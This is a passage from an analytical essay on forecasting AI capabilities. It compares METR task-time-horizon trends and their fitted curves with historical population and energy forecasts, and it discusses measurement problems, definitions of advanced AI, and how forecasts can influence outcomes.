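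The curve failed because population growth stopped speeding up as populations became larger and more technically advanced. People had fewer children as they became richer and came to expect their children to survive. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted by Slashdot, calls the episode a warning about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances".

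Von Foerster probably didn't expect the date to come true. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation* (2026) that it was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster expected society to develop some control on its own growth. The original paper's subtitle includes the condition that population "grows as it has grown in the last two millennia". This makes the date a projection rather than a forecast, and a 1962 follow-up by the same three people has "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts'" in its title.

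Later researchers refitted the curve and got different dates. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. That is far outside von Foerster's range, which included the uncertainty in fitting a hyperbola but not the possibility that a hyperbola was the wrong curve. Yakovenko gets 2030, but says the population will peak that year at 8.23 billion rather than become infinite.

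That peak already looks too low. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) puts the population at about 8.3 billion in October 2026. The comparison is not exact, because Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly below the UN's. But the UN expects the population to keep growing until the 2080s and reach 10.3 billion. If that projection is roughly right, Yakovenko's peak is about 20 percent too low, while von Foerster's version of the curve projected far too many people.

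### Faster-than-exponential curves in AI forecasts

Some AI forecasters use curves that also reach infinity on a definite date. They assume that each doubling of the task time horizon takes less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes time *T* and every later one is shorter by a fraction *r*, then

time until the horizon is infinite = *T* + *T*(1 − *r*) + *T*(1 − *r*)² + … = *T* / *r*

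Von Foerster's curve is almost exactly the case where *r* is one half, and 33 years divided by a half gives the 67 years from 1960 to 2026. For AI, suppose that the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time. The horizon then becomes infinite after 40 months. The table compares this curve with an ordinary exponential that keeps doubling every four months:

| Time from now | Doublings, exponential | Doublings, shrinking by 10% | Ratio of the two horizons |
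|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 years | 6 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| 3 years | 9 | 21.9 | 7,400 |

After a year the two curves differ by only 30 percent. That is far too little to detect when METR's interval for a single model can span a factor of 12, so a forecaster can choose either curve without contradicting the data. But the curves are far apart after three years, so the choice determines most of the long-range forecast.

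The AI Futures Project defends the steeper curve, which it used in *AI 2027*. In a reply to a reader, the group agreed that exponentials are generally much more common, but said that a faster-than-exponential curve suits METR's trend in particular once the forecast extends to artificial general intelligence. One argument is that an AI able to do everything skilled people can would not fail at any particular task length. By METR's definition, its horizon would then be infinite, which an exponential never reaches. The reader objected that any AI is a finite system, so its horizon might grow from ten years to a thousand but would stay finite.

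A horizon of a thousand years would be infinite for most practical purposes, which weakens the reader's objection. A bigger weakness is that the argument gives no date for the arrival of such an AI and no reason the doublings must shorten smoothly along the way. It only covers where the curve must end if the AI arrives. The blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* has the same problem more obviously. It fits a hyperbola to several AI series on the grounds that a singularity needs a function that reaches infinity at a finite time, but any growing series fitted that way will produce a date.

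Critics of *AI 2027* focused on this curve. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* examined the scenario's forecast of when AI would be able to do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response by another reader, calls the curve unjustified and says that its author set the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero when trying out the model. The forecasters accepted some of the criticism. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing the errors and weaknesses that titotal and another critic had found moved the median date in one version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029.

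Events since then have matched the forecasts better than that correction. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR's central estimate for Anthropic is right, AI's speedup of AI research is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR's shrinking doubling times also fit a faster-than-exponential curve, but they fit an exponential that switched to a higher rate in 2024 about as well, and the two curves imply very different results for 2029.

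The feedback in these forecasts resembles von Foerster's. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that population growth used to drive technology because more people meant more researchers, and that this loop broke when population growth slowed. AI could restore it by letting companies turn money into researchers. The supply of AI researchers would not depend on how many children people choose to have, but it would depend on chips, electricity and experiments, and a shortage of any of these could stop each doubling from being faster than the last.

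### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the growth in METR's time horizons might already be slowing. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 leading models in METR's data, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted the curve

horizon = *γ* × σ(*δ*₁ × release date + *δ*₂)

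σ is the S-shaped function used for benchmark scores, which runs from 0 to 1, so *γ* is the ceiling. The other two parameters set the steepness and timing of the rise. Growth in hours per month is fastest at the inflection point, where the horizon is half the ceiling. METR had reported that this point was far in the future in its own sigmoid fits. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

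That date implies a low ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the fitted curve passes close to most of the measurements, so the horizon on 6 June must have been a little lower than that. The ceiling is twice the horizon at the inflection, or less than about five hours.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers measured error. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so it penalises a curve for being wrong by a given factor. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, which penalises a curve for being wrong by a given number of minutes. Consider two misses by an imaginary curve:

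| Measured horizon | Curve | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 25 | 0.48 |
| 137 minutes | 127 minutes | 100 | 0.006 |

When errors are measured in minutes, the 7 percent miss on the later model counts four times as much as a factor-of-two miss on the earlier one, but in logs it counts about one-eightieth as much. A fit in minutes is therefore barely affected by the early models, whose horizons were a few minutes or less, and mainly follows the last seven or eight. Their horizons rise in roughly a straight line from late 2024, as the middle of a sigmoid does.

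Logs are the better choice here because the uncertainty in METR's time horizon estimates is proportional to the horizon. An estimate may be off by hours for a model with a horizon of several hours, but not for one with a horizon of a few seconds. Squared error works best when all the measurements are about equally uncertain on the scale used, and time horizons come much closer to this in logs.

The reported scores show the same problem, since they reflect how each curve was fitted as much as the shape of the growth. Ge and colleagues' sigmoid has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If these are square minutes, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. But METR's line was never fitted to minimise errors in minutes. A more flexible exponential model in the same paper, fitted in a third way, scored 2,875, more than eight times the error of METR's simple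 one.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a language model's time horizon is its basic ability multiplied by a reasoning factor, each following its own sigmoid. They prove that the product of several sigmoids with inflection points spaced out in time grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as one sigmoid after another levels off, and finally stops growing. In their fit to METR's data, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026.

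On this view, exponential growth is a series of breakthroughs, each of which takes over as the previous one runs out. Alexander describes the air speed record similarly. Jets replaced propeller aircraft, and the record rose with each generation until it reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, where it has stayed because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Forecasting such a series requires judging whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, a question Ge and colleagues leave to others.

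They acknowledge that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, because there were too few AI models to hold any back, and that their statistical models have more parameters than METR's. They also say that comparing scores across different methods is unfair and that nobody has validated the assumption that the components multiply. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say their aim is to show how fragile forecasts of it are. But their conclusion makes a stronger claim, describing growth as "plateauing or possibly linear".

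Later models went far above the fitted ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours by January, before the paper appeared. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, GPT-5.2 had a horizon of about 5.9 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 (first reported as 14.5, then corrected) and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at least 16. By November, GPT-6 Astra was at about 40 hours. The estimates become less reliable at longer horizons, but even the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

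METR had meanwhile changed its tasks, but this does not seem to explain the jump. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that replacing the old estimates with new ones where possible left the long-run doubling time unchanged at 196 days.

The two-part model did somewhat better but was also too low. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattened after that. Doubling GPT-5's time horizon every seven months gives about seven hours for that month, but Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February. METR's original trend was too slow as well, so the sigmoid's failure doesn't show that a constant doubling time is right. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* also gave a slowdown in 2026–27 as its best guess, but allowed that progress might speed up instead.

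METR's report that it sees no sign of slowing is also weaker evidence of continued exponential growth than it sounds. If the horizon follows a logistic curve, it is only 10 percent below the initial exponential when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and 50 percent below when it reaches half, at the inflection. With a doubling time of four months, getting from a tenth to half takes about a year. A slowdown could therefore begin well before anyone could distinguish it from measurement error.

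Progress could also slow on some kinds of work but not others. In METR's November update, growth was still exponential on tasks whose answers a computer can check. But when AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### How long should an unexplained trend last?

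Alexander gave Ge and colleagues first place in what he called a hall of fame for mistaken sigmoids, which is a little unfair because they said they were not making a rigorous forecast. He says the best way to forecast a trend is to understand what produces it, as an epidemiologist can by estimating how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. If nobody understands the process, he recommends Lindy's law, which says to expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

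The rule follows from one assumption, that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Let *a* be its age so far, and let *f* be the fraction of its total life that has passed, which is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The total life is *a*/*f*. The trend lasts at least *t* more years if *a*/*f* is at least *a* + *t*, which means that *f* is no larger than *a*/(*a* + *t*). Since *f* is uniform,

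chance of lasting at least *t* more years = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

This is a Pareto distribution. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so *a* is seven years. The chance that the trend lasts two more years is 7/9, or 78 percent, so the chance that it ends sooner is 22 percent, as Alexander says. The chance of lasting *t* more years is one half when *t* equals *a*, so the median is another seven years. Alexander says the trend should continue that long "on average", but the mean of this distribution is infinite. A 95 percent interval for the remaining time runs from about two months to 273 years, so a forecaster learns little from age alone.

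The start date is a serious problem, and Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. Other reasonable choices give very different answers:

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 (years) | Chance of ending within two years (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 | 13 |
| GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017 | 9 | 18 |
| "Scaling era", 2019 | 7 | 22 |
| First OpenAI reasoning model, September 2024 | 1.7 | 54 |

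These figures describe different trends, so they don't contradict one another. The rapid growth that began with reasoning models could end while the slower improvement since 2012 continues. But a forecaster has to decide which trend matters before applying the rule, and that decision can change the result by a factor of four.

The rule also counts any change in a trend as its end, including an acceleration. METR's seven-month doubling time, for example, has already ended because growth sped up. The chance that AI progress levels off within two years is therefore lower than 22 percent, but the rule can't be used to calculate how much lower.

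Alexander's examples don't test the rule either. He chose UN fertility projections, solar power and the METR sigmoid because in each case somebody had predicted too early that the trend would end. Someone arguing the opposite could be just as selective and choose the baby boom, the American energy forecasts of the early 1970s and von Foerster's curve. Yakovenko dates the hyperbolic trend in population to about 1700, which made it about 260 years old in 1960. Lindy's law gives a trend of that age a 4 percent chance of breaking within ten years, yet population growth peaked within that time. If the trend was two thousand years old, as von Foerster thought, the chance was 0.5 percent. To test the rule properly, someone would have to list many trends without knowing how they ended and then count how many lasted.

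The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is doubtful too, because people start to argue about a trend when it has become spectacular, which may be late in its life. Forecasters also know roughly how long AI training runs can usefully get and how much companies can spend, so for at least one part of the trend they have better evidence than the trend's age. Alexander agrees that such knowledge should come first and offers the rule only to people who don't trust the models built on it.

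Lindy's law is most useful over short periods. Metavert extends METR's trend to month-long tasks by mid-2027, a little over a year after Alexander wrote. If the trend began in 2019, the law gives it about an 86 percent chance of lasting that long. Alexander concludes that anyone who says AI will never reach some worrying level must either explain what will stop it or say why Lindy's law doesn't apply. That is reasonable if the trend would reach the level within a year or two. If the level is ten years away, the trend has only a 41 percent chance of lasting long enough under the same law, so a forecaster who expects AI to reach it also needs to explain why.

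## Do the AI measurements support a long extrapolation?

The AI measurements support an extrapolation of a year or two much better than one of a decade. Demographers can project far ahead partly because a head count measures the same thing in 1950 and in 2050, even though census takers miss people and projections have often started from a population figure about 3 percent wrong. AI benchmarks, however, saturate within a few years or even months, as models approach the maximum score, and researchers then replace them with harder ones. METR has used three sets of tasks since March 2025. In March 2026, soon after METR had introduced the second set, Cotra called it nearly saturated.

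To extend a trend across several tests, a forecaster has to know how scores on the old test translate into scores on the new one, but few tests last long enough for forecasters to work this out. When Epoch AI studied whether AI progress had sped up, the main limit on its analysis was the shortage of benchmarks that cover enough model releases.

### Costa's audit of the public record

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from public data and became an audit of that data. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, including closed systems, whose developers keep the model weights private, and open-weight systems, whose weights anyone can download.

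| | Closed | Open-weight | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in the sample | 27 | 35 | 62 |
| With an estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 | 43 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| With both | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Seven models can therefore be used to relate compute to time horizons. The missing estimates aren't random, because companies have become more secretive. None of the closed 2026 models in the sample has a compute estimate. The existing estimates can also be wrong, since Kaplan says that public figures for Anthropic's models have typically been too high.

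Costa also found that 52 of 71 quantitative results (73 percent) came from METR's second set of tasks, so a single mistake at METR can affect most of the record at once. In March 2026, for example, METR (2026) described a modelling error that had made growth look too fast. Correcting it lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of older models by less.

Most world population figures also come from one organisation, the UN, but the US Census Bureau makes its own estimates, which differ from the UN's by less than 1 percent. Nobody has run a second programme like METR's for long enough to provide a similar check. Costa points out that the percentages describe this sample, not the whole field. The ECI draws on dozens of benchmarks, so it depends much less on METR.

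Seven models have time horizons from both the first and second sets of METR tasks. Costa used them to fit

log₂(new horizon) = *a* + *b* × log₂(old horizon)

If *b* is 1, the new tasks multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. Costa estimated *b* at 1.21, with a 95 percent interval of 1.02 to 1.39. At 1.21, if one model's horizon is ten times another's on the old tasks, it would be about 16 times the other's on the new ones. A doubling time of seven months would become 5.8 months for the same models.

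Seven models are too few to settle this. METR found that its long-run doubling time didn't change when it switched to the new estimates, but it could not replace all the old estimates. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a *b* that differs from 1 by 10 percent would take about 31 models measured on both sets, but the whole sample has only 26 models with a METR horizon.

The choice of scale can matter even more than the number of models. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 in log odds, 1.31 in raw percentages and 1.98 in logarithms. MMLU-Pro has different questions and requires more demanding reasoning, so Costa does not treat it as a new version of the same test. But forecasters who join old and new benchmarks into one series also have to choose a scale, and they often don't mention the choice.

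### Doubling the human time does not always double the difficulty

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. A simple version of their approach is

log odds of success = ability of the model − β × *f*(log₂ of human time)

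where *f* converts human time into difficulty. In METR's method *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend, as long as longer tasks never became easier on average, and their curves predicted results left out of the fitting better than the straight line did.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

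For example, suppose that difficulty rises by one point for every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans, except between 3 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only 0.2 points. If models gain one point a year, their time horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes in about ten weeks. A forecaster who extended that trend would expect the horizon to reach 5 hours in another ten weeks, but it would take a year.

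Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. The flat stretch also can't explain why growth has been faster since GPT-5. GPT-4 was in that stretch, with a horizon of about four minutes, but GPT-5 was already past it, where the curve suggests growth should have become harder. The problem for a long extrapolation is that nobody knows the shape of *f* for tasks that take a person months or years. The time horizon would jump across another flat stretch and appear to plateau on a steep one.

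ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is more reassuring about growth, because the doubling time barely changed even when the horizons shifted. For example, accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, which is one to two months of progress at the latest doubling time.

A constant error in the level shifts a distant forecast date no more than a near one, so this result is encouraging for long forecasts. But it covers only the range of tasks METR has used so far.

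### Tasks that need judgment

Even a perfect measurement of performance on benchmark tasks would be a poor guide to performance on different work. In METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues noted that models did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks.

AI time horizons have also grown rapidly outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times of two to six months in several kinds of software and reasoning tests, including science questions and mathematics contests. These rates amount to fourfold to 64-fold growth a year. METR warned that each result was noisy, but said that together they pointed to a similar trend. However, most of these tests have answers that a computer can check.

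METR's November 2026 update also covered tasks that need more judgment. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

That is progress, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from ratings like these. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of their November report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

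The gap probably arises because the skills that are easiest to measure are also among the easiest to train. A benchmark trend therefore probably overstates progress on other skills. This matters a great deal for forecasts of automated AI research, because researchers also have to choose which questions to pursue and may not find out for months whether they chose well.

### Naam's comparison with real work

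Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam estimated METR time horizons from models' ECI scores and compared them with the length of the tasks that AI completed inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

The gap was even larger for the best models available on 1 September 2026. Their estimated 80 percent horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied.

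Naam's OpenAI data come from a November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The report's success rates for longer tasks, as given in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), allow a rough check. The first two rows below are OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished a task without help. The last two come from fitting a logistic curve of the kind METR uses to those estimates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

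| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |

The 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios, and it grew slowly, as Naam says. But the 50 percent horizon grew almost as fast as METR's. The same success rates therefore show slow or fast growth, depending on how reliable the AI has to be. These figures are rough because each curve has only two points and the 80 percent horizons are far below the shortest tasks used.

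Even at 50 percent, the 2.2 hours for work at OpenAI is still far below GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours on METR's tasks, a gap of about 18-fold. If the gap stays that size, real work lags the benchmark by about 15 months at METR's latest doubling time, but if the gap keeps growing, no fixed correction will work.

Naam lists three objections to the comparison: the ECI may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the tasks may be impossible.

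Converting ECI scores into time horizons seems to exaggerate the gap. In its original paper, METR found that 80 percent horizons were about a fifth as long as 50 percent horizons. If that ratio still holds, GPT-6 Astra's 80 percent horizon is about 8 hours, well below the 26.7 hours that Naam estimated for an earlier date.

METR's own 80 percent figures may be too high as well. METR (2026) notes that its two-parameter curve doesn't fit the top and the bottom separately, so better results on hard tasks can lower a model's 80 percent horizon. METR had not yet switched to a more flexible curve, partly because the 80 percent horizon was "kind of an afterthought". The LessWrong post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that the 80 percent figures are about ten times too high, because METR's method ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.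 A tenfold correction would shrink Naam's model-matched gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about three- or fourfold.

Anthropic might be further ahead, but the public evidence is limited. According to the Rundown AI, METR measured Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and calls on it to release them. Asking for the data is a fair answer to anyone who relies on unpublished evidence, but the lack of data doesn't show that Anthropic's internal horizons are short.

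Impossible tasks could greatly affect whether an AI reaches an 80 percent success rate. If 15 percent of the tasks that researchers give it can't be done as described, it has to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. If more than 20 percent are impossible, no model can reach 80 percent. METR's tasks have fewer such problems because people have completed most of them. But real work does include badly specified tasks, and an employee can often notice the problem and ask about it. An AI that fails to do so is less useful, so it would be wrong to remove all these failures from the data.

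Company data have the same weakness as benchmarks, because the tasks change. OpenAI's researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would raise the success rate even if the models had not improved. They may also delegate harder work as the models improve, which would hide progress.

Success rates differ greatly between types of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but 25 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. If researchers gave AI only these two kinds of work and raised the share of checks from 40 to 60 percent, overall success would rise from 47 to 57 percent with the same models.

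Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of 40 hours doesn't mean AI can do a week of ordinary work. The claim that real progress is far slower is less well supported, because it depends heavily on the 80 percent threshold and covers only a few months.

### What counts as advanced AI?

AI forecasters are predicting different things because "advanced AI" has no agreed definition, whereas everyone who projects the population in 2050 is forecasting roughly the same thing. Sarma and colleagues ask when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. Cotra asked in a 2020 report when AI would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The AI Futures Project asks when a company would prefer having only AI researchers to having the best human researchers working without AI.

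The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns against treating such milestones as interchangeable. He distinguishes delegating tasks to AI from automating them, and argues that automating every task still doesn't automate the whole process or guarantee faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Narayanan expects people to keep the work that is too hard to specify as a task. If he is right, even an accurate forecast of when AI will do all the tasks in a job might be of little use for predicting when AI will replace the people who do that job.

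Costa argues that a dated forecast needs a defined target, a measure of progress towards it and a threshold for when AI has reached it. Even with the same measure and growth rate, changing the target can move the date by years. Every row of the table except the last starts from METR's 40 hours in November 2026, or 8 hours at 80 percent. The last row starts from OpenAI's internal 12 minutes. A working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000.

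| Target | Date if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long benchmark tasks, 50% success | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| Month-long benchmark tasks, 80% success | early 2028 | mid-2029 |
| Year-long benchmark tasks, 80% success | spring 2029 | mid-2031 |
| Year-long tasks in real research, 80% success | late 2030 | mid-2034 |

Two people who agree on a doubling time of 3.6 months could therefore publish dates more than three years apart. With a seven-month doubling time, the dates could be more than six years apart. The last row is probably optimistic, since it assumes that performance at 80 percent reliability in real work improves as fast as benchmark results.

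A target without a threshold is hard to score even after its date has passed. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, by OpenAI's estimate, agents finished only 35 percent of the four- to eight-hour tasks that researchers gave them. The claim and the estimate can both be true because the definition doesn't include a required success rate.

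OpenAI's next goal is to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. The AI Futures Project expects a more demanding milestone of its own in 2027 if nobody slows development. Unless OpenAI states how much of the research the system must do and how reliably, people could disagree in March 2028 about whether the company has met its goal.

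## How far does the comparison with population and energy hold?

The comparison is more useful for showing how AI forecasters may go wrong than for estimating how large their errors will be. Population and energy forecasters repeatedly gave ranges that were too narrow, and AI forecasters have no obvious protection against the same mistake. But the percentage errors from those fields don't apply to AI, because the quantities tracked in AI grow far faster, their trends change more often, and AI may be speeding up its own development.

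### Four conditions for a testable model

Craig and colleagues take a test for forecasting models from a 1992 RAND report by Hodges and Dewar. People can validate a model, in the sense of having good reason for high confidence in its predictions, only if its subject meets four conditions:

1. People can observe it.
2. Its structure stays constant over time.
3. Its structure stays constant when conditions outside the model change.
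4. People can collect ample and accurate data about it.

Satellite orbits meet all four conditions, which is why satellite navigation works. Long-range energy use meets neither the second nor the third. Its structure changed after the 1973 embargo, when energy use stopped rising in step with GDP.

California's power cuts of 2000 and 2001 illustrate the third condition. The state's demand forecasts were usually within 5 percent. But a dry winter in the northwest reduced the hydroelectric power available to California, many power plants shut down at once, and flawed market rules made manipulation possible. Hardly anyone in the power market had expected this combination, and an accurate demand model could not have predicted it.

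Population projections are more accurate than energy projections because censuses count people directly and people age at a fixed rate. But birth rates change, and wars and migration can throw off a forecast for a single country, though they affect the world total much less.

AI falls short on all four conditions. Anyone can test a public model, but companies rarely disclose how much compute they used to train it. A 2026 forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, tried to explain the sudden jump in capability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The jump might be temporary if the model had used an unusually large amount of compute. The post's figure of 10²⁷ operations was only a guess based on Anthropic's total computing supply, because there were no reliable estimates for recent models.

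The structure has not stayed constant either. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times as steep. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. If that is right, part of the recent trend comes from a shift that developers can make only once.

There is little evidence on the third condition for AI, because the data come from years of rapidly rising investment. Nobody knows what the capability trend would look like after a long fall in spending. The data are also limited because only seven models in Costa's sample have both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

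| Condition | Population | Energy | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Constant over time | Ageing yes, birth rates no | No | No |
| Constant when outside conditions change | Mostly for the world, often not for countries | No | Hardly tested |
| Ample and accurate data | Mostly | Mostly | No |

Energy is therefore the closer comparison. The conditions don't indicate how large a forecast's errors will be, so they don't imply that AI forecasts will turn out worse than energy forecasts. Hodges and Dewar thought that nobody could quantify the errors of models that fail the test. That seems too strict, since Kaack and colleagues built useful ranges from EIA's past errors.

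A model that fails the test can still be useful. Craig and colleagues point out that building a forecast exposes gaps in the data and can prompt people to fill them. Costa's audit of the public AI record began this way.

### Counting lead time in doublings

World population grows by about 1 percent a year, which would double it in about 70 years. METR's latest estimate has the task time horizon doubling every 3.6 months. To compare forecasts of such different series, we can measure lead time in doublings:

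lead time in doublings = lead time / doubling time

| Series | Doubling time | Lead time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 70 years | 30 years | 0.4 |
| US energy use, as Dupree and West projected it in 1972 | 20 years | 28 years | 1.4 |
| Task time horizon, long-run trend | 7 months | 2 years | 3.4 |
| Training compute | 5.2 months | 2 years | 4.6 |
| Task time horizon, latest trend | 3.6 months | 2 years | 6.7 |

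On this scale, a 30-year population forecast is equivalent to a seven-week time-horizon forecast, and a two-year time-horizon forecast is equivalent to a population forecast of more than 450 years.

Suppose a demographer and an AI forecaster each overestimate the growth rate by a fifth. After 30 years, the demographer's population figure is 6 percent too high. After two years, the AI forecaster's time horizon is too high by a factor of 2.5. But the population reaches the projected level six years late and the time horizon about five months late, and both delays are a fifth of the lead time. Past errors are therefore easier to apply to forecasts of when AI will reach a given level than to forecasts of the level it will reach by a given date.

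Old forecasts can be scored in the same way, by comparing the doublings they missed with the doublings that occurred:

| Forecast | Doublings that occurred | Doublings missed | Missed as share of occurred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN world population in 2000, made in 1958 (growth since 1950) | 1.3 | 0.05 too many | 4 |
| Dupree and West, US energy use in 2000 | 0.5 | 1.0 too many | over 200 |
| 210-day doubling from GPT-5, to November 2026 | 4.1 | 1.9 too few | 46 |
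| 135-day doubling from GPT-5, to November 2026 | 4.1 | 0.6 too few | 16 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 3.0 | 0.7 too few | 25 |
| Cotra, March 2026 | 1.7 | at least 1.3 too many | at least 76 |

The AI forecasts look much better here than in percentages. They were less accurate than the UN's but far more accurate than Dupree and West's. That comparison makes them look slightly better than they should, because Dupree and West's was among the worst energy forecasts, and all four AI rows depend on METR's single measurement of about 40 hours. A doubling also means different things in different series. Doubling a population is always the same proportional change, but doubling the length of a task doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount.

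Doublings are a good measure for errors in the growth rate, but not for outside shocks. A recession or a war is about as likely in the next two years however fast AI improves, and a large data centre still takes about two years to build. A two-year AI forecast therefore leaves little time for a shock like the oil embargo, though developers could easily change their methods in that period. Population forecasts cover periods long enough for several wars, but populations turn over slowly, which limits the forecast errors.

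### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of trouble can lead people to prevent it. Craig and colleagues argue that such a forecast has succeeded even though its numbers turn out wrong.

Energy studies in the 1970s had this kind of influence. Martin Greenberger and colleagues surveyed nearly 200 energy experts, and even those who gave Amory Lovins's low-energy scenario the lowest grade for quality gave it an A for influence. Another study called for conservation through regulation, and Greenberger's team wrote that "its heresy became the new orthodoxy within four years".

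These warnings may therefore have caused some of Americans' unexpected energy savings. Nobody knows how much, since higher prices after the embargo would have reduced energy use anyway.

Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. The Californian planners who expected electricity demand to slow in the 1970s relied on a technical analysis that later shaped state and then federal efficiency laws. Demand was lower than it would have been without those laws, and utilities cancelled orders for many planned power plants. The planners were right partly because lawmakers acted on their work.

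Setting an ambitious target does not ensure that it will be met. In 1973 President Nixon announced a plan to end American oil imports by 1980, with a graph that had little or no analysis behind it. Imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973.

In 2026 some AI developers began to call for slower progress. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR was studying Anthropic at the time and found that it was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier. But the study ended less than seven weeks after Amodei's call, so it is weak evidence about whether a slowdown will follow.

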